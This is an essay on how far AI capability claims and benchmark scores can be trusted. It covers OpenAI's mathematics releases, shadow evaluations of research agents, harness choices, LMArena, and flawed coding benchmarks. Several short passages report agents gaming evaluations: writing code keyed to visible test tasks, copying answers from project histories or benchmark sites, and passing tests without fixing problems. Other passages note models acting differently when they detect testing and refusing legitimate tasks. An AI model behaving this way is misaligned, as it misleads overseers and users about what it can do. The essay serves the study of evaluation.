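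Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was technically correct. It is less certain that the proof answers the question people cared about. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that it seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Lean cannot settle this sort of dispute because it checks only whether a proof establishes a given statement, not whether the statement is the interesting one. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

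The origin of the proof caused a larger argument. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that OpenAI began the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had solved a related problem. OpenAI first had nearly 100 agents work for about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid. It then put about 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied.

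Even on OpenAI's account, people made the important choice of which problems to attempt. Martin Hairer, a mathematician in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to fall, and the rumours gave OpenAI a further reason to think that a solution was within reach. Recognising that a problem is ready to be solved is part of the work. The agents may have written the whole proof without help, but their success is weaker evidence of how they would do on a famous problem chosen at random. According to OpenAI's figures, the agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted, of which roughly 130 billion were for Navier–Stokes, so more than half of their output went to other problems.

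Mathematicians have so far learned little from the 166-page manuscript. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing". If mathematicians value a proof mainly for the methods they can learn from it, this one is unfinished even if every step is valid.

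### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Some of the claims would be remarkable if they are correct. Among them, International Business Times lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a problem in operator algebras open since the 1940s.

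OpenAI improved on its August announcement by giving the number of problems it had posed, about 4,000. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that it should also publish the ones its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Without them, nobody can tell whether the failures were mostly famous problems or minor ones. Some of the questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of these, and suspected that the model had posed them itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the 4,000 problems were not simply questions that mathematicians wanted answered, and a success rate on them would be hard to interpret.

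OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, responded that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. The company withheld the prompts and published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* adds that some prominent results did not follow the standard procedure. One of these was a result on the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability.

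Machine checking covers less than half of the release. In the first counts, 127 of the 372 families, or 34%, had Lean code. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* later gave a figure of about 42% of the main results. OpenAI may have added proofs in between, as it had promised, or the two counts may use different definitions.

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit had discovered the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

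Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but this is not an error rate, because nobody has said how many of the unformalised proofs have been checked. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his area. He thought seven were relevant and found that only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious ones.

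Specialists have also disagreed about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop, while Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who could not understand the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it away.

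By late November, Infobae still reported only the same three withdrawals, and most of the results without Lean proofs still awaited expert review. Engadget had written that OpenAI's mathematical advisory group confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group had not endorsed them. OpenAI said only that it had consulted the group about how to release the results.

### When outsiders set the question

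In all these cases the developer chose the problems and decided what to announce. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that reports of AI contributions to AI research are similarly "biased towards successes". Researchers can avoid this bias by setting the question themselves and publishing the result whatever it is.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent using two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a certain kind of model is given data that differ from its training data. The agent got the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 for running the model, and further credits for experiments. It had full internet access but could not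 look up the answer. The original authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this method a shadow evaluation.

The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders found the agents' first hypotheses similar to those the human authors had started with. But both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

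The problem was mostly the agents' judgement. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too quickly and presented the weak negative results as findings. In the personas project, the agent had planned to spend about 42 hours exploring but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would help. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". The agents had a subagent review their drafts. It never recommended acceptance and identified many of the faults that the graders later complained about, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

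Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden experiments, misrepresented them or exaggerated the results. They were surprised that the agents abandoned marketable claims in favour of negative results.

Sceptics also made mistakes here. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve of their collaborators. Nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors they could not resolve, which did not happen. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of producing a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance.

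Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, had their own preferred approaches to the questions, and were co-authors of the study. The human papers had taken months, so the result does not show how a person would have done in six days. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness went no better. According to R&D World, that agent spent its budget too fast, using all $3,000 in just over two days, while the two Claude agents spent too little, each using less than half.

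Blind peer review would remove the graders' bias but bring back selective reporting, since a developer can submit many machine-written papers and announce only the acceptances. Sakana AI, which makes an automated research system, reported that it had submitted three manuscripts to a workshop in 2025 and that one scored above the acceptance threshold, so readers can interpret that result in light of the other two submissions.

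Agents have done better when a computer can score each attempt. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, let an agent search for the best mixture of training data for a small model that handles images and text. The agent had 11,000 hours on H100 chips and raised the average test score from 58.8% to 62.8%. The human-built mixture it beat was a strong baseline, developed with more than 200,000 chip-hours of work. Hugging Face chose this project and published the result itself, so the result shows what an agent can do in such a search but not how often agents succeed.

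METR got more modest results when it asked agents to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already heavily optimised. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 proved, on careful checking, to be random noise. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

These findings may soon be out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. But the questions in the shadow evaluations had taken people months, and the agents failed at deciding what to investigate, a skill that matters less when someone has already defined the task.

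### Whether a low success rate matters

Defenders of the discovery claims can reply that genuine new results now exist, and that nobody judges mathematicians by how many of their attempts fail. Human research also has a low success rate. Contributors to the project that METR used told the organization that they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

The amount of computing used also supports this reply. OpenAI said that the average result in its October release used computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If failed attempts used as much as successful ones, 4,000 attempts for 372 families of results would average about 32 hours per family. That would be very little computing for solving a serious open problem, even if the true figure were several times higher.

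But somebody also has to check the results. Suppose a specialist needs 20 hours to check a paper. If one paper in ten is correct, specialists spend 200 hours checking for each correct result. If nine in ten are correct, they spend about 22. If a computer can do the checking with almost no human effort, the success rate hardly matters. The reply is therefore strong for results with Lean proofs and much weaker for the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes only problems whose solutions a computer can verify, because people find ordinary mathematical papers laborious to check and make mistakes, and AI systems are not yet reliable enough to check advanced material.

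Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, which could have reduced the burden on specialists. Even then, people would have had to judge whether each result was new and important, and whether the formal statement matched the original question.

Checking takes more work outside mathematics. Biologists have to run laboratory experiments to find out what ART does. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs of the agents that wrote the two AI papers, in addition to the graders' reviews. If a system produced a hundred such papers and only one was good, checking them could easily take researchers more time than the system saved.

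The success rate also matters to a mathematician who wants help with a particular problem. OpenAI's overall rate of about 9% is a guide only if that problem resembles the 4,000 that OpenAI posed, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it does without the list of failures.

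## How test conditions raise or lower benchmark scores

A benchmark should prevent failures from being left out, because its makers fix the tasks in advance and every failure lowers the score. But someone still chooses the harness, the version of the model to enter and the way to mark the answers. If a developer tries several set-ups and publishes the best score, that score is a selected result, even if it is an accurate average over hundreds of tasks. Badly chosen conditions can also make a score much too low.

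### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. Its scores reflect how efficiently a model plays compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness in September 2026.

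The two harnesses differ mainly in what information Astra retained between moves. Before each move, the model produces private reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. The Standard harness retained only the notes Astra wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter also retained the private reasoning from earlier moves, and it used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

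| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Each headline figure is the best of six scores, and the figures come from different effort levels. This hardly affects the comparison, since the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. The harness affected scores far more than effort did. With no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra beat its best score in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

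ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies because it gives every model the same simple interface, with everything needed to solve each game. ARC Prize also believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed under these conditions.

OpenAI had argued for a different standard two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its engineers had been puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When the engineers kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as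 much output. OpenAI recommends that testers use both features because it trains its models to work with them and uses them in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

OpenAI is right that the second score is closer to how the product performs, so it is more useful for deciding whether to use Astra in Codex. Comparing Astra with another model requires testing both in the same harness. Even then, the comparison may be unfair, because discarding private reasoning probably hurts a model more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning.

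TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the comparison that spread most widely set Astra's 99.9%, from a different harness, against Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. TNW had printed the same comparison in its own launch coverage. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement over Sol.

The human baseline can also mislead. ARC Prize states that humans can solve all of the games, but this means only that some people can solve each one. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra's 99.9% is therefore far above a typical person's score on these games. It doesn't show how Astra would do in open-ended use, and ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

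### Publishing the best of many versions

A developer can also select among versions of a model. The best-documented case involves Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which allows for the strength of each opponent. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then:

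probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with an 11-point lead just under 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had privately tested many versions of their models in the Arena and published only one score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release and ten from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models in the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that visitors saw one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

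To measure the benefit of testing several versions, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. The researchers also simulated testing more versions, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

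LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, and that the size of the simulated gain depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. In its own simulation, choosing the best of 50 identical models after 3,000 votes added only about 11 points, and this advantage disappeared as new votes came in. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

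Much of the disagreement about luck results from differences in the number of votes. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of roughly 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, two identical models would finish at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, so the gap between the copies was unremarkable. But the best of 27 identical models would look about 20 points better than it was, by the same reasoning as for the best of ten scores. LMArena's estimate is probably lower because it assumes more votes per model, which narrow the margins. Luck could therefore determine which of several closely matched models ranks first, but it could not put a mediocre model at the top.

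Some differences between versions are real, and LMArena argues in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. This is a good answer if that version is better in general, but it may only be better at pleasing Arena voters. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that a model can improve in this narrow way. When they trained a model partly on Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automatic test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the experiment does not show how much the model's Arena rating would have risen.

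Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public reply did not address developers choosing among dozens of versions. He wrote that hiding the other scores also deprives the community of information about how well developers are doing. By September 2025, LMArena had changed its policy so that scores based on votes from before a model's release are marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This change addresses lucky scores, but developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately, so readers cannot see how many versions a company rejected.

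### Coding tasks with leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, contains 500 tasks based on real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads the report and changes the code, and hidden tests then check the result. OpenAI helped create this version in 2024, when three experts reviewed each candidate task to remove faulty ones. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

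The company had asked engineers to examine 138 tasks that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem report. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't include.

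The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 difficult tasks, though people have sometimes applied it to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. If nobody could pass those tasks without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure real improvement.

Contamination, in which a model's training data includes benchmark tasks or their solutions, could give the model details that it needs to pass the tests but that the task descriptions leave out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, one each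 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three reproduced parts of the original human-written fixes or the wording of the tasks, in some cases exactly.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, and OpenAI reports that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. But the company doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to any model's score. Its conclusion that further gains no longer reflected real improvement is plausible for the last few points, where faulty tasks were common, but applies much less to the large gains of earlier years.

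OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, with five reviewing each task, classed 249 as broken, or 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an earlier, independent audit of the whole set, in which 15–24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable.

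Strict tests lower scores by rejecting good solutions, as in SWE-bench Verified, while weak tests raise scores by accepting incomplete ones. The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That is about 587 tasks passed, but by the agents' count only 531 tasks were sound. The leading model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, or 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests, good guesses about missing requirements and copying may each explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

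### Success on the examples provided

Even without leaked answers, a system can fit the examples it has seen too closely. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking coding agents to build other agents for a customer. In ten of the 25 jobs, the builder worked from scratch, using a written description of what the customer wanted, such as an agent that translates scientific papers and displays the original beside the translation. The builder could test its work on two example cases. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six cases that the builder had never seen.

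Five models attempted each of these ten jobs. In 11 of the 50 attempts, the builder's product scored at least 90 out of 100 on the two examples. Those 11 products averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

Fitting the products closely to the examples explains only part of this drop. The unseen cases also tested functions that the customer had requested in writing but neither example covered. In the translation job, one example was a four-page document with a scanned page, while an unseen case had two columns and a paragraph that ran across a page break. Many products also crashed or ran out of time. Only one of the 11 had the answers to its two examples written into the code. The customer would be equally disappointed whatever the cause, but the 9.9 reflects a broader test, not just new questions.

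Another part of the study offers a cleaner comparison, with visible and unseen tasks drawn from the same pool. In five jobs, the builder received a working agent and had to improve its score on an existing benchmark. On average, the improved agents gained 13.1 points on the visible tasks and only 1.8 on the unseen ones. Some of the 13.1-point gain is luck, because the researchers kept whichever version had scored highest on the visible tasks. But Wang and colleagues also found code designed around those tasks in 14 of the 25 attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, built an office assistant that looked for keywords and followed a separate set of instructions for each type of visible task. The assistant gained 59.4 points on the visible tasks and lost 15.1 on the unseen ones.

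Examples still helped in a smaller experiment with the translation job. Builders that saw no examples produced agents that scored zero, while builders that saw two produced agents that averaged 34.3. Results also varied greatly between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol built the same addition to a tutoring program three times under the same conditions, and the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. Most of the study's figures come from a single attempt per job, so its averages are more reliable than its ranking of individual models.

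AI developers can see most public benchmarks and run them as often as they like, so a rising score can come from fitting the benchmark even if no answers enter the training data. Private test tasks reduce this risk. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering work, makes such fitting measurable by scoring each finished product with the same formula on the provided and hidden test cases.

### Whether the score measures what its name suggests

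A benchmark can have new tasks, perfect marking and a fair harness, and still measure something narrower than its name suggests. This problem is called construct validity, and Raji, Bender and colleagues made it central to the debate in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). The title refers to a Sesame Street book about a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, but whose last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

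Raji and colleagues argued that AI researchers treated a few influential benchmarks as measures of general ability. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was taken to measure vision in general, and GLUE, a set of language tests, to measure language understanding. But any dataset contains a limited number of tasks that particular people chose for particular reasons, so making it larger does not make it universal. Raji and colleagues wanted researchers to keep using benchmarks for specific questions, but to stop presenting the results as progress towards general ability.

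The problem has persisted since those two benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to assess how well each test matched the ability it claimed to measure. It warns that when the match is weak, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading and may misdirect research and policy. The review ends with a checklist for benchmark designers.

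SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can reproduce past repairs to 12 Python projects, judged by tests that were already written. Software engineers also have to decide what is worth building and write code that a project's maintainers will accept, which passing the tests does not guarantee. Even if the score accurately measures how well a model repairs code with clear tests, it can be a poor measure of how well the model would do the whole job of software engineering.

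One way to check construct validity is to see whether a score predicts performance elsewhere. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' results on earlier ARC-AGI tests with their Arena ratings and found only a limited correlation. They concluded that tests of "intelligence" are a poor guide to usefulness. The comparison is less decisive than they suggest, because Arena votes are also an imperfect measure of usefulness. A weak correlation shows that ARC-AGI and Arena measure different things, but not which is closer to what users need.

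### Scores that are too low

Some of the largest measurement errors make systems look worse than they are. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) gives an extreme example from SecEval, a multiple-choice test of cybersecurity knowledge. The benchmark allowed five tokens for each answer, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so all 2,189 questions produced an error message instead of an answer. The marking software searched the error messages for the letters A to D, occasionally found the right one, and reported a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

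Most mistakes are less obvious. A length limit that cuts off only the longest answers might lower a score by ten points without making anyone suspicious. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that testers who see no successes in many attempts first suspect a broken task or marking program. This is sensible advice, but a score of zero can also be accurate. Astra's failures on most of the Erdős conjectures are unsurprising, since no mathematician had solved those problems either.

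CAPTCHAs and web pages that block automated visitors have a similar effect. Whether to count the resulting failures depends on the claim. They are weak evidence about an agent's research skills, but a user whose agent is blocked in the same way doesn't get the work done.

Refusals can also lower benchmark scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) distinguishes models that openly refuse a task from those that stop working on it without explanation, and notes that benchmarks usually score both as failures. A refusal is a failure for a customer with a legitimate request, but it is not evidence that the model is unable to help an attacker.

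Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write in the second *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that this has become more common, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. They also report that models increasingly exploit loopholes in tests, which can raise their scores.

Marking errors are easier to correct, because a tester can compare the task, the answer and the mark given. Some benchmarks list a wrong answer as the correct one, so a model loses points for a correct answer. Others check the steps instead of the result and reject a valid solution because the agent used its tools in an unexpected order. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that a test should check exactly what the task asks for. For example, if the task requires a particular program, a test that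 checks only the finished file will give credit to an agent that used a different one.

It also recommends that testers report whether each failure came from the task, the recorded evidence, the marking or the agent. To do this, testers have to read the logs, which can also reveal undeserved successes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* mentions cybersecurity agents that found the answers to their challenges on blogs, and web-browsing agents that went to the site hosting the benchmark.

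These errors do not reliably cancel out. Scores that companies publish for their own models are more likely to be too high than too low, because a developer usually investigates a surprisingly low score, as OpenAI did with ARC-AGI-3, but has less reason to investigate a surprisingly high one. An outsider who tests many models with one simple harness lacks the developer's motive to investigate low scores, and may report scores that are too low because no single set-up is best for every model. For example, in Wang and colleagues' translation job, GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 in Codex and 42.8 in another harness, OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash did far better in DeepSeek's own harness than in Anthropic's.

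### What a combined index can answer

Combining many benchmarks makes a comparison less dependent on the faults of any one of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index does this by assuming that each model has a single level of capability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which determines how steeply scores rise as capability increases. The index predicts that a model's score on a benchmark will be:

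score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50%. Epoch AI fits C, D and a to the recorded scores. A higher C means a model is more capable by this measure, but the units are arbitrary and C is not a percentage.

The index is good at comparing models over long periods. Older benchmarks become too easy and newer ones were too hard for early models, so no single test can cover the whole period. As long as the benchmarks overlap, the formula can place models on one scale even if they have no test in common. The method works because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. This correlation is evidence for claims of general ability, and a much better reason to expect progress to carry over to new tasks than any single demonstration.

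People can still disagree about what the shared factor is. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and attributed this to general intelligence. Godfrey Thomson replied in 1916 that the same pattern could arise if each test drew on a different mixture of many separate abilities. Dhar and colleagues connect this dispute to AI and argue that testers should measure how widely a model succeeds without assuming that a single property explains it. A forecaster can use the index without knowing which explanation is right, but the answer affects how far to expect the pattern to extend to work unlike the benchmarks.

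Like any average, the index also doesn't show which tasks a model fails at. Dhar and colleagues point out that of two models with the same average, one may fail at easy tasks and the other only at the hardest, and that a user would find the second far more predictable.

An index also cannot remove an error that most of its benchmarks share. One contaminated test among many has little influence, but if developers choose favourable harnesses for all of them, every score will be too high. The effect can be large. On the formula's scale, raising Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9% is about twice as big a step as going from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%. Similarly, if nearly all the benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, the index will measure ability at checkable work.

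A company that wants an agent to handle its invoices therefore cannot use the index alone to predict how often the agent will succeed. It would also need to measure how difficult its invoices are on the same scale by having several models process a sample of them.

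## Expert review and repeated runs of benchmark tasks

A company that tests an agent on a sample of its own invoices still has to decide what counts as a success. An entry can pass an automatic check but be useless to the accountant, and an agent that handles an invoice correctly once may get it wrong the next time. Researchers have asked experts whether they would accept agents' finished work, and have run the same tasks several times to see whether the results are consistent.

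### Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

The maintainers of an open-source software project decide whether to merge a proposed change, or patch, into the official code. SWE-bench Verified replaces their judgement with automatic tests. In March 2026 METR reported a study in which four maintainers, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 of the 500 tasks. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and METR did not tell them which patches came from people.

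The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had originally accepted all of them. Maintainers differ in taste, and these four worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on. METR therefore treats 68% as the acceptance rate to expect for acceptable work under this kind of review, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

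Five models each attempted 95 tasks, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed the tests. The maintainers would have merged about 21% of all attempts, or about 31% after the adjustment. METR puts the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' merge rate at 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. The maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests.

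METR's margin of error for the gap leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% acceptance rate for human patches, which is based on only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points. Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the comparison unfair to the models. On the other hand, METR told them to overlook missing tests, although maintainers usually insist on tests. None of these problems seems large enough to eliminate the gap.

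When METR also counted patches that the maintainers rated at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' adjusted scores were still about half their test scores. About 85% of the human patches met this looser standard.

Some rejections were about code quality, for example when a patch was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Others were more serious, because the patch broke something else or didn't fix the reported problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Opus 4 raised the acceptance rate very little. Many of its patches failed only on quality where earlier ones had failed the tests, which is progress, but a maintainer still could not merge them. GPT-5 passed nearly as many tests as Claude Sonnet 4.5 but wrote substantially worse code.

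Tests can also be too strict, as OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found. METR checked for this by having the maintainers review 31 failed patches from 27 tasks. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one task. This suggests that overly strict tests rejected few acceptable patches in these three projects, though one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The tasks were also small, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

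It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in one of the three projects the gap appeared to narrow. METR calls this part of its evidence weak, so it offers only weak support for a forecast.

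### Two tests of paid work

Most jobs have no automatic tests, so two benchmarks from the autumn of 2025 used human judges to cover a wider range of paid work. The best model did as well as an experienced professional nearly half the time on one benchmark, but the best agent on the other produced acceptable work in only one project out of 40.

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks that professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created from their own work. The tasks cover 44 occupations that are mostly done on a computer. Each task takes an expert seven hours on average and consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's own finished product. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the professional's product with a model's without being told which was which, and spent over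 an hour on each comparison. They judged the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases.

The comparison was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. Random disagreement pulls a win rate towards one half, so the true gap between Claude and the professionals may have been somewhat larger than the measured one.

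In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 whole projects, most of them from freelancers on the hiring website Upwork. The freelancers supplied the client's brief, the input files, the work they had delivered, and a record of how long it took and what it cost. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took less than 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compared each agent's delivery with the freelancer's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the commissioned work.

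The best agent, Manus, succeeded at six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at five each, GPT-5 at four, and Gemini 2.5 Pro at two. Manus's six were cheaper than average, so it earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the freelancers had charged for all 240.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals in 44 occupations | Mostly freelance projects in 23 categories |
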